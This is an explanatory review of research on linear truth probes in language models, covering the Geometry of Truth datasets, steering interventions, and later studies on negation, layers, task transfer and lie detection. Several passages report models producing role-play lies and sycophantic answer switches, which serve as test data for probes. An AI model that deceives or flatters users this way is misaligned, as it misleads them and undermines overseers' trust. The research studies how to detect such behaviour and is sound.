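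The main weakness of CCS is that other properties also reverse between the two texts. For example, if every prompt quoted someone's opinion, one answer would agree with that opinion and the other would not, so a probe for agreement could satisfy the formula perfectly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Marks and Tegmark add that CCS generalises worst on models that predict each token from the earlier ones, as most of today's language models do. The only such model in the original tests was GPT-J, on which CCS reached 61.7%.

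### The statements

Marks and Tegmark thought part of the confusion came from the test data. Earlier datasets included statements that were ambiguous, misleading or too hard for the model, and a probe's mistakes on them are weak evidence of how the model represents truth. So they wrote simple statements that the models would almost certainly understand, with one topic and one sentence pattern per dataset.

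| Dataset | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine." (true) | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | "The city of Paris is not in France." (false) | 1,496 |
| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." (false) | 354 |
| Negated translations | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'." (true) | 354 |
| Larger than | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." (false) | 1,980 |
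| Smaller than | The same pattern with "smaller" | 1,980 |
| Conjunctions | "It is the case both that …" with two city statements | 1,500 |
| Disjunctions | "It is the case either that …" with two city statements | 1,500 |

Marks and Tegmark built their datasets to prevent easy shortcuts. Many large cities are in China, so if false countries were chosen evenly, a statement ending in "China" would usually be true. They instead chose each false country as often as it appeared in the true statements. For the conjunctions, they made each of the two claims true independently with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, so that both are true half the time. Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed the ambiguous translations by hand.

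The Geometry of Truth also adapted three messier datasets from earlier work, to test whether a direction found on clean statements would also work on them. One was Azaria and Mitchell's company statements. Another contained claims written by GPT-3 and labelled by people, some of which are not clearly true or false, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable".

A model trained to predict text represents which text is probable, and true statements are often more probable than false ones. A direction that seems to represent truth might therefore represent probability instead. Marks and Tegmark measured how closely the two are related with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 if two quantities rise together perfectly, 0 if they have no linear relationship and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns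 to it is 0.85 for the cities dataset and 0.95 for the Spanish translation dataset. A probe that has been shown to work only on these two datasets could be detecting probability rather than truth.

For the negated statements, the correlation is reversed, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although "France" makes the sentence false. A probe that tracked only probability would therefore get most negated statements wrong.

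The "likely" dataset also tests whether truth probes only measure probability. It contains 10,000 passages generated by an earlier model, LLaMA-13B, such as fragments of product descriptions and programming questions. Each passage ends in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The passages are not factual statements, so a probe trained to distinguish the two kinds of ending learns about probability without any examples of truth. If truth probes only measured probability, this probe should classify true and false statements as well as they do.

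### Locating the relevant activations

Marks and Tegmark replaced one activation at a time in the patching experiment with Chicago and Toronto to find the activations most likely to represent whether a whole statement is true.

In LLaMA-2-13B, patching mattered in three places. One was the city's own token, where the patch probably just replaces Chicago with Toronto. Another was the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer. Applying the model's output step directly to these activations gave top-scoring tokens like "true" and "TRUE", so the activations already contained the answer.

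The remaining place was the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. By this point the model has processed the whole statement but not the words that prompt it for a verdict. Marks and Tegmark judged these activations the most likely to represent truth, though patching alone can't establish that they do, and used them in all their later experiments.

LLaMA-2-7B also gathered information about the statement at the full stop. LLaMA-2-70B did so for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations. The best place to look for a truth direction can therefore depend on the kind of statement, even within one model.

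### Truth in the top two components

Marks and Tegmark next plotted the activations at the full stop using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest spread without using the true/false labels. This time they gave the model only the statements, without labelled examples or a request to judge them. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, true and false statements from the clean datasets separated in the top two components, so whether a statement was true was among the largest sources of variation in these activations.

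The separation appears suddenly in the early-middle layers. It appears about four layers later for conjunctions than for single statements about cities, as expected if the model evaluates the two halves before combining them.

The plots also show structure unrelated to truth. In the interactive charts that accompany the paper, Marks and Tegmark point out a second axis in the "larger than" data that seems to represent how far apart the two numbers are. True and false statements separate just as well when the numbers are close, such as fifty-eight and sixty-one, as when they are far apart. Among the conjunctions, the statements that name the same country twice form a small separate cluster. For the company statements, the top two components mostly distinguish the three sentence patterns used to write them. But true and false company statements separate when plotted on the axes found from the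 city statements.

True and false statements often separate in the same direction across datasets, as they would if the model had a single truth direction and nothing else varied, but some datasets separate in opposite or perpendicular directions. In LLaMA-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate in opposite directions, so true statements of one kind are on the same side as false statements of the other. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two kinds separate in the same direction. In LLaMA-2-7B, surface details, such as whether a statement contains "eighty", dominate the plot.

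A similar change occurs across the layers of a single model, LLaMA-2-13B. In the early layers, the direction from false to true city statements is opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions are roughly perpendicular by layer 12 and line up in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations contain a second feature, which goes with truth in one dataset and against it in the other. For cities it could be close association, like that between "Beijing" and "China". A small calculation shows how this would produce the rotation. Suppose truth moves an activation by $+a$ or $-a$ along one axis, and association moves it by $+b$ or $-b$ along another at right angles. True city statements name an associated pair, so they lie at $(a, b)$ and false ones at $(-a, -b)$. For negated statements the association is reversed: true ones lie at $(a, -b)$ and false ones at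 $(-a, b)$. The direction from false to true is therefore $(a, b)$ in one dataset and $(a, -b)$ in the other, and the cosine between the two is

$$\frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

If association is three times as strong as truth, the cosine is −0.8 and the axes are nearly opposite. The cosine is 0 if the two are equally strong and 0.8 if truth is three times as strong. If truth gradually gained strength relative to association from one layer to the next, the model would produce the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw.

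The Geometry of Truth offers this account as a best guess, and other pairs of features could produce the same plots. But the account is testable. If it is right, the association parts $b$ and $-b$ cancel in a probe trained on both datasets together, and only the truth part remains, so this probe should transfer better than one trained on city statements alone.

When Marks and Tegmark plotted two datasets together, they first subtracted each dataset's average, because otherwise the two clouds of points would have been displaced from each other. Their probes also have no offset and work on centred data. Their results are therefore evidence that different datasets share a direction from false to true, but weaker evidence for a truth region, meaning one fixed part of activation space that contains the true statements of every dataset.

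### Transfer between datasets

For the transfer tests, The Geometry of Truth trained probes on five different training sets: statements about cities, those statements with their negations, "larger than" comparisons, both kinds of number comparison, and the "likely" passages. It compared logistic regression with the mass-mean probe. Where the training set contained statements and their opposites, it also trained CCS on the pairs. It tested every probe on all the true-or-false datasets.

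Adding opposites to the training data improved transfer. For cities, most of the gain came on negated Spanish translations, so the probe may just have learned to handle the word "not". That doesn't explain the result for number comparisons, where adding "smaller than" to "larger than" also improved average transfer, although the other datasets contain nothing like either. This fits the idea that training on opposites cancels out a misleading feature.

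In the best single result, probes trained only on number comparisons in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, whichever training method Marks and Tegmark used. The two kinds of statement have almost no words in common. Garg's audit later found that many number comparisons can be labelled correctly from their wording alone, but that cue doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary.

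Transfer improved with model size. Larger models store more facts, but this alone doesn't explain the improvement, since a model could store two facts and still represent their truth along different directions. Marks and Tegmark conclude that small models mostly represent surface properties, while larger ones also represent more abstract properties shared by many kinds of true statement. Their evidence comes from three models in one family.

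Probes trained on the "likely" passages did poorly overall. They were accurate on Spanish translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some datasets where the two conflict. So the models must represent something about truth beyond how plausible a text is.

Some combinations of data transferred badly for reasons nobody has explained. The mass-mean probe trained on cities and their negations did poorly on the 70B model, but the one trained on both kinds of number comparison did well. Marks wrote on the forum LessWrong that disjunctions had never transferred well to or from the other datasets. Marks also found that adding negated statements to the training data usually made probes slightly worse on statements without "not".

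*How well do truth probes generalise*, an independent test on much more varied data, trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, the version of the 13B model tuned for conversation, using eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. Each probe's score was its accuracy on a new dataset as a share of what probes trained on that dataset could achieve. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes scored above 80%. The best, a mass-mean probe trained on a task about sorting texts by topic, scored 92.8%. But probes transferred best between datasets from the same original paper, which suggests that they also picked up the style of each paper's prompts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports sharper limits, including kinds of lying on which truth probes fail.

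### Turning false statements into true ones

In their last experiment, Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses these directions. They gave it two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third without a label, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two labels. To see whether they could change the model's verdict, they shifted the activations at the end of the third statement along each probe's direction, adding a vector $\theta$ when the statement was false and subtracting it when it was true. None of the probes had been trained on Spanish translations, so this also tested the directions on a new kind of statement.

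They scaled $\theta$ so that, by the probe's own score, adding it turns the average false statement of the training data into the average true one. Then they measured how far this moved the model's answers. Let $PD^+$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ over true statements, $PD^-$ the same average over false statements, and $PD^-_*$ the average over false statements after adding $\theta$. The normalised indirect effect is

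$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}.$$

For true statements that the intervention pushes towards false, the formula is the same with plus and minus swapped. As an invented example, suppose the model's average is 0.6 on true statements and −0.6 on false ones, a gap of 1.2. If adding $\theta$ raises the average on false statements from −0.6 to 0.42, the effect is $1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85$. A value of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and a value of 1 means the model now labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. Because the measure is an average of probabilities, 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of the answers changed.

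| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
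| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller than | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| "Likely" passages | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
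| "Likely" passages | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

When trained on cities and their negations, the mass-mean direction almost completely reverses LLaMA-2-13B's true/false labels, with effects of 0.85 from false to true and 0.97 from true to false. Logistic regression trained on the same data has effects of 0.33 and 0.52. The two probes classify Spanish translations about equally well, so the difference appears only when their directions are used to change activations. On the 13B model, the mass-mean direction has the largest effect for all four sets of true and false statements. On the 70B model its lead is smaller, and logistic regression is slightly ahead in two of the eight comparisons.

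Part of the mass-mean probe's advantage may come from its longer step. The scaling rule makes its step exactly the vector from the average false activation to the average true one. Any other probe's step follows that probe's own direction and is only as long as the vector's projection onto it. If the probe's direction is 60 degrees from the vector, the step is half as long. The table therefore compares direction and step length together, and some of the logistic regression directions might do better with a longer step.

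Training on opposites had mixed effects. Adding negations to the city statements strengthened the effect of the mass-mean direction on the 13B model. Adding "smaller than" to "larger than" weakened it, from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53, although the resulting probe classified Spanish translations more accurately. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this. If their idea about a second feature is right, combining the two datasets removes that feature from the step and leaves the truth part unchanged. That feature would then have caused much of the earlier effect, and it would be hard to interpret the "larger than" direction as truth.

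### The "likely" direction

The most awkward results are in the last row of the table, for the mass-mean direction from the "likely" passages. This direction was trained on no true or false statements, and it classifies truth badly. Yet its intervention scores on LLaMA-2-13B are 0.70 from false to true and 0.54 from true to false, well above the 0.13 and 0.19 of logistic regression trained only on city statements. On the 70B model, it scores 0.68 from false to true, higher than most of the truth directions, but 0.27 from true to false, far below all of them.

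Marks and Tegmark suggest that the choice of test statements may explain this result. The interventions were all tested on Spanish translations without "not", for which truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95. If a push towards "probable text" makes the model treat a translation as likely, the model may well call it true. Negated translations would separate the two explanations, because the probable ones are mostly false. A push towards truth should still make the model answer TRUE, while a push towards probability should tend to make it answer FALSE.

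The "likely" step may also work simply because it is large, or because it raises the probability of the word TRUE whatever the statement says. A comparison with random steps of the same length would help rule out the first possibility, but the table doesn't include one. The logistic regression direction from the same passages had almost no effect on the 13B model, so training a direction on probable text is not enough by itself to produce the effect.

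Marks and Tegmark list this among the questions they could not answer, and it leaves the causal evidence weaker than the evidence from transfer. The probability probe failed on the transfer data in which truth and probability conflict. The probability direction often worked in the interventions, but these used only data in which the two agree. The best truth directions still had larger effects, so the experiment shows that the model's verdict depends on what these directions encode, but not that they encode only truth.

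### Truth and common belief

Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean only whether a factual statement is correct. Their experiments don't cover whether a model answers questions correctly or is deceiving anyone.

*The Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that its data can't separate truth from several closely related properties. Every true statement in its clean datasets is also uncontroversial, easy to verify, widely believed and acceptable to educated people. A direction for any of these properties would pass the same tests. Using simple statements made the experiments clean but also created this problem. Separating truth from common belief requires false statements that most people accept, or true ones that most people reject, and a model that has learned their correct truth values.

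*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes close to such a test. It compares a truth probe, trained in Marks and Tegmark's way, with a second probe that separates false statements people believed in some past era from statements considered false even then. The two probes' directions are nearly perpendicular, so the truth probe probably does not detect whether people of a given era accepted a statement. This evidence is modest because unrelated directions in such high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular anyway, and because it concerns what people used to believe rather than what most people believe now. The paper also acknowledges that its truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

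The other limitation Marks and Tegmark name is that they studied only LLaMA-2 models. This has become less serious. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on conjunctions and disjunctions in Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model from the same company. The probes worked less well on disjunctions, which matches Marks's own experience.

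## Whether one direction separates true from false everywhere

The directions that Marks and Tegmark found carry over from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, but both kinds of data consist of short factual sentences. Other researchers have since tried truth probes on negated sentences, counting problems, exam questions, models' own answers and several kinds of lying. Some conclude that a language model has one general truth direction, and others that it has a different one for each kind of task. They disagree partly about why a probe trained on one kind of data fails on another. The model could have no shared direction, or the training data could have been too narrow to reveal it.

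### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifier on Meta's 60-layer LLaMA 30b and tested it on negated versions of the same kind of sentence, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover layers 52, 56 and 60.

| Topic | Affirmative sentences | Negated, none in training | Negated, some from another topic in training |
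|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A classifier that had learned nothing relevant to negated sentences would label about half of them correctly. An accuracy of 37% means that the tested classifier tends to call false ones true and true ones false. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned some feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in general.

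CCS, the method that looks for truth without labels, did no better. On pairs made of a sentence and its negation, it was right 50–57% of the time, although its probes met their training goal almost perfectly. At the last layer, they gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, but these probes had a hidden layer, and a nonlinear probe can use differences that remain once the averages match.

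Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better data would solve the problem. They show that properties other than truth can always satisfy the consistency test in CCS. For any property $P$ of a statement $x$,

$$\Pr(x \text{ is true and has } P) + \Pr(x \text{ is false or lacks } P) = 1 .$$

A probe for "true and widely believed" is as consistent as a probe for "true". Researchers can label only statements that are clearly true or false, which excludes statements like "France is hexagonal". Marks and Tegmark acknowledged this limitation in their own data.

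Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection is that a probe can extract accurate verdicts that the model itself never acts on. Similarly, a man could predict share prices accurately by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answers. The forecasts would depend entirely on the uncle, but they would not be his opinions. Levinstein and Herrmann take three conditions for a representation from a 2023 paper by Harding: the activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them, and it must be possible for them to misrepresent the property.

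Two later papers dispute what the failure on negations shows. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Yuntai Bao and colleagues attribute it to weaker models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success, so the number of topics is a poor measure of how well the probes worked.

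In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) retrained the probe on negated statements. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the retrained probe separated true from false as well as it did for the original sentences. This model's activations therefore distinguish true negations from false ones, and a probe that fails on them is using the wrong boundary. The two findings are compatible because a model could separate both kinds of sentence along different directions.

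### A general direction and one that depends on "not"

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler turned this idea into a formula in *Truth is Universal*. They approximate the activation of a statement as

$$\hat a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, $t_G$, always points from false to true. The polarity-dependent direction, $t_P$, points from false to true in affirmative statements and the opposite way in negated ones. Bürger and colleagues chose the two vectors to minimize the squared error of this approximation.

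The vector $t_P$ corresponds to the second feature that Marks and Tegmark had guessed at. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P$, so it works on negated statements if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$ but labels them backwards if $t_P$ is longer. Training the probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$.

The formula also suggests why adding negations helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. For the test on scientific facts, they added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones in the training data. If a share $f$ of the statements is negated, the mass-mean direction is $t_G + (1 - 2f)\,t_P$, so a share of about 3% leaves about 93% of $t_P$. This is only a rough guide because their classifier was a nonlinear network, but about 97% of its training statements were still affirmative.

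In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the fitted directions behaved as the formula predicts, even on topics left out of the fit. Scores along $t_G$ had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Scores along $t_P$ had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models.

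They also tested whether two directions are enough by averaging the true and the false activations for each topic and applying principal component analysis to the averages. For affirmative statements alone, one component accounted for about 60% of the variance. With negated statements included, the first two accounted for more than 60%, and they matched $t_G$ and $t_P$ with cosines of 0.98 and 0.97. Adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations produced no important third component.

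These percentages are for averaged activations. Averaging removes most of the variation unrelated to truth, and in the raw activations the same two components account for only about 10% of the variance. There is also some information about truth outside the plane that $t_G$ and $t_P$ span. When Bürger and colleagues removed that plane, a probe could still separate true city statements from false ones, but it no longer worked on other topics. They therefore conclude only that truth takes up *at least* two dimensions.

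The TTPD classifier uses $t_G$ together with a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. Within each kind, true statements lie further along $t_G$ than false ones, but the cut-off differs slightly between the two kinds, so TTPD needs the second direction to classify both accurately.

The hardest test used lies that the model itself produced. Bürger and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct 26 role-playing scenarios, each with and without a reason to lie. In one, an estate agent who needs a sale hides a termite problem from a buyer. They kept the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. TTPD, trained only on simple factual statements, classified 94% of these replies correctly, compared with 91% for a mass-mean probe, 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. Logistic regression had matched TTPD on factual statements about unseen topics, so accuracy on statements similar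 to the training data did not predict which probe would work on lies.

Bao and colleagues left TTPD out of their comparison. They expected it to have little advantage in stronger models, where the directions for affirmative and negated statements agree more closely, and in their trials its outputs resembled those of the mass-mean probe.

### How the directions change between layers

Bürger and colleagues read all their LLaMA3-8B activations from layer 12, because true and false statements were furthest apart there. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 on, a probe trained on plain city statements separates new true ones from new false ones almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated statements is close to 0. From the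 middle layers on, the probes classify both kinds well.

They also measured $t_G$ and $t_P$ at each layer. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounts for about 33%, and by layer 16 $t_G$ accounts for more than $t_P$, whose share shrinks. The probes therefore invert while $t_P$ is stronger and recover once $t_G$ is stronger, as the formula predicts.

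Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure in *Truth is Universal* is specific to a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. This makes the structure less fundamental but strengthens the case for a general truth direction, because that direction becomes more dominant as the computation goes on. Marks and Tegmark saw the same change across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

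Reading from too early a layer does not explain every failure to generalize. Levinstein and Herrmann read their activations from the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b, well after the general direction should have become dominant. Their result could instead be due to unbalanced training data or the weakness of an early model.

### Harder statements

Poulis and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty with statements that take more and more steps to check. Six tasks use the same knowledge about cities, and three use arithmetic.

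| Task | Example or description |
|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." |
| Negated fact | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| Counting among two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." |
| Counting among five cities | The same pattern with a longer list |
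| Double counting among six cities | Separate counts for two countries |
| Arithmetic with one, two or three operations | "37 + 15 = 52." |

For the first four tasks, probes reach almost perfect scores in the early to middle layers. Counting among two cities is one of the easy tasks, probably because the model can check whether both cities are in the country without counting. For longer lists and for arithmetic, probes can detect truth only in later layers, and less clearly.

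A probe trained on two-city lists has an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists reaches 0.82. So the activations contain information about the longer lists that the two-city direction doesn't capture. Most of the drop from near-perfect scores to about 0.8 comes with the third city. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation also do much worse on two or three operations, and those trained on two operations stay below 0.65 on three.

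Yet a probe trained on one-operation sums has an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks at layer 25. Statements about sums and cities have almost nothing in common except that they can be true or false. In this model, the direction separated true from false better after a large change of subject than after an extra step of reasoning within the same subject.

This result has at least two explanations. The model might store the truth of hard statements along different directions. Or it might not have finished the count when it reaches the full stop. In that case, it has not yet determined whether the statement is true, so a general direction could not represent the answer, and the probe that scores 0.82 may be detecting a partial result. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions correctly, which would help distinguish these explanations.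 The harder statements are also longer, and the largest model they tested has 9 billion parameters.

### Adding an instruction

Most truth-probe experiments show the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also tried instructing the model to judge the statement, and compared the directions found with and without the instructions. The table describes the results for simple facts.

| Text before the statement | Text after it | Similarity to the bare-statement direction |
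|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Close to zero |
| "Is the following correct?" | None | High |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Mostly low, but higher than with an instruction to judge |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Mostly low, but higher than with an instruction to judge |

The question alone hardly changes the direction, and neither does the choice between a colon and a full stop after "Answer". The direction changes greatly only when the prompt includes both the question and the cue to answer. At the cue, the model is about to give its answer, so the probe may be finding a direction for that answer rather than for the truth of the sentence the model has just processed. If so, the direction is not tied to one particular word, since prompts that ask for "TRUE or FALSE" produce nearly the same direction as prompts that call for a yes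 or a no.

Instructions can also help a probe transfer between tasks. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transfers only weakly to simple city statements without an instruction, but reaches 0.96 with one. The five-city lists remain difficult under every prompt. A truth direction measured on bare statements is therefore a poor guide to the direction active when a model answers a question, even if the facts are the same.

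### A model's own answers

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for separate directions in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer questions from seven datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. They used another language model to judge whether each answer was right, and trained a linear probe for each dataset to predict that judgement from the activation at the end of the answer.

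The probes transferred well between trivia datasets but poorly between most other pairs. The cosine between two probes' directions was usually below 0.5, but it exceeded 0.7 for the probes trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two general-knowledge datasets. Most pairs of sparse probes, which use as few coordinates of the activation as possible, shared less than 15% of their coordinates.

"Orthogonal" is a loose description of directions with these cosines. The activations have 3,584 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would indicate substantial agreement. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports values closer to zero. It compares directions for science exam questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions in five models. Most of the cosines were between −0.17 and 0.17, and none was above 0.31.

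Azizian and colleagues then tested whether more varied training would help. They trained a probe on six of the datasets and tested it on the seventh, where it scored well below a probe trained on the seventh. The best weighted sum of the six separate probes did not close the gap. Neither did a more flexible system in which a small network chose among 16 nonlinear probes.

On an unseen task, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and more than 69% in a fifth of cases. Stricter cut-offs lowered the average to 9%, but also lowered the share of right answers the probes accepted from 52% to 24%.

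However, these experiments test whether a probe can predict a model's errors, which is different from testing whether it can detect the truth of a given statement. When a model answers a question wrongly, it may represent its mistake as true, so a probe that predicts such errors has to find signs of ignorance or doubt. Those signs could easily differ between a trivia question and a long calculation. Poor transfer of error prediction is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth along separate directions.

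The direction that probes learn from plain statements extends partly to question answering. Bao and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts and used it to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA. Before filtering, 55% of the answers were right. The probe kept 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those were right, so over a third of the answers it kept were still wrong. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, probes trained on simple facts ranked right and wrong answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

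### Changes of wording

Haller and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that truth representations depend on how closely a sentence resembles the model's training text. They altered true and false statements by adding typing errors and stray punctuation, using unusual word order, and machine-translating them into French and Spanish. They retrained the probe on each altered dataset, so a low score cannot come from applying a direction learned from the original statements to the altered ones.

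They estimated how unfamiliar each dataset was from the model's perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, this is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the AUROC for separating true from false statements in Azaria and Mitchell's data started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. It also fell on harder question sets and in most other models. The decline was fastest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and barely present in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, so greater size did not prevent it. AUROC fell about as fast on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form as on the rest.

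Haller and colleagues interpret this as shallow knowledge. Some of the decline may have a simpler cause, because damaging a sentence can make its meaning unclear. The sharp drop in scores after translation is harder to explain this way, since translation did not make the text less familiar. But in *Truth is Universal*, where a native speaker checked every translation, the German statements scored only a few percentage points below the English ones. Errors by the translation software may therefore explain part of the difference between the two results.

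This evidence is more relevant to a truth region than to the number of truth directions. If no probe can separate the true altered statements from the false ones, there is no different truth direction for a linear probe to find. The true and false statements have moved closer together or become mixed.

### General and specific directions together

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Zhuofan Ying and colleagues argue that both sides are right. They propose that a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in only one, and many in between. A probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of these directions, and how well it works in other domains depends on the mixture.

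Their main data cover five types of truth.

| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

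They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lies, they recorded a model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the expert's choice. In the "expectation-inverted" data, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects a false statement and a true one counts as the lie.

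In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any of the five types worked well on the other four, but these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, sycophantic and expectation-inverted. The labels explain part of the failure on the expectation-inverted data. A probe for literal truth should score near 0 there, because the labels are reversed, and a probe for honesty towards the user should score near 1, so a result near 0.55 fits neither. The labels in the sycophantic data aren't reversed, so the failure there is clearer evidence of a limit on how far the probes generalize.

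A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them, including both kinds of lying. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general directions exist and that training on one domain fails to find them.

A probe can separate true from false on every task in its training data even if the model has no shared representation of truth. Suppose truth moved activations along a different, unrelated axis in each of seven tasks. The sum of the seven axes would still separate true from false in all of them, because each task's own axis is part of the sum and the other six add only noise.

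A probe's success on a task left out of its training is better evidence. Azizian and colleagues' probes failed that test after training on six tasks, though six may be too few. Ying and colleagues cite work by Junteng Liu and others in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new ones. The transfer among the five truth types is also evidence of real overlap, since each probe was trained on only one type.

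### Why ordinary cosine misleads

Ying and colleagues also explain why the angle between two probes is such a poor guide to transfer. Their activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 200. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect its verdicts, yet ordinary cosine gives them full weight. They replace it with the Mahalanobis cosine,

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

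where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations.

The two measures can differ widely. Let the probes be $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$, and let the activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is $(1 - 100)/101$, or −0.98, so the probes look like opposites. The cosine that includes the covariance is $(1 - 0.01)/(1 + 0.01)$, or 0.98. The probes classify almost every activation the same way because the activations barely vary along the axis on which the probes disagree.

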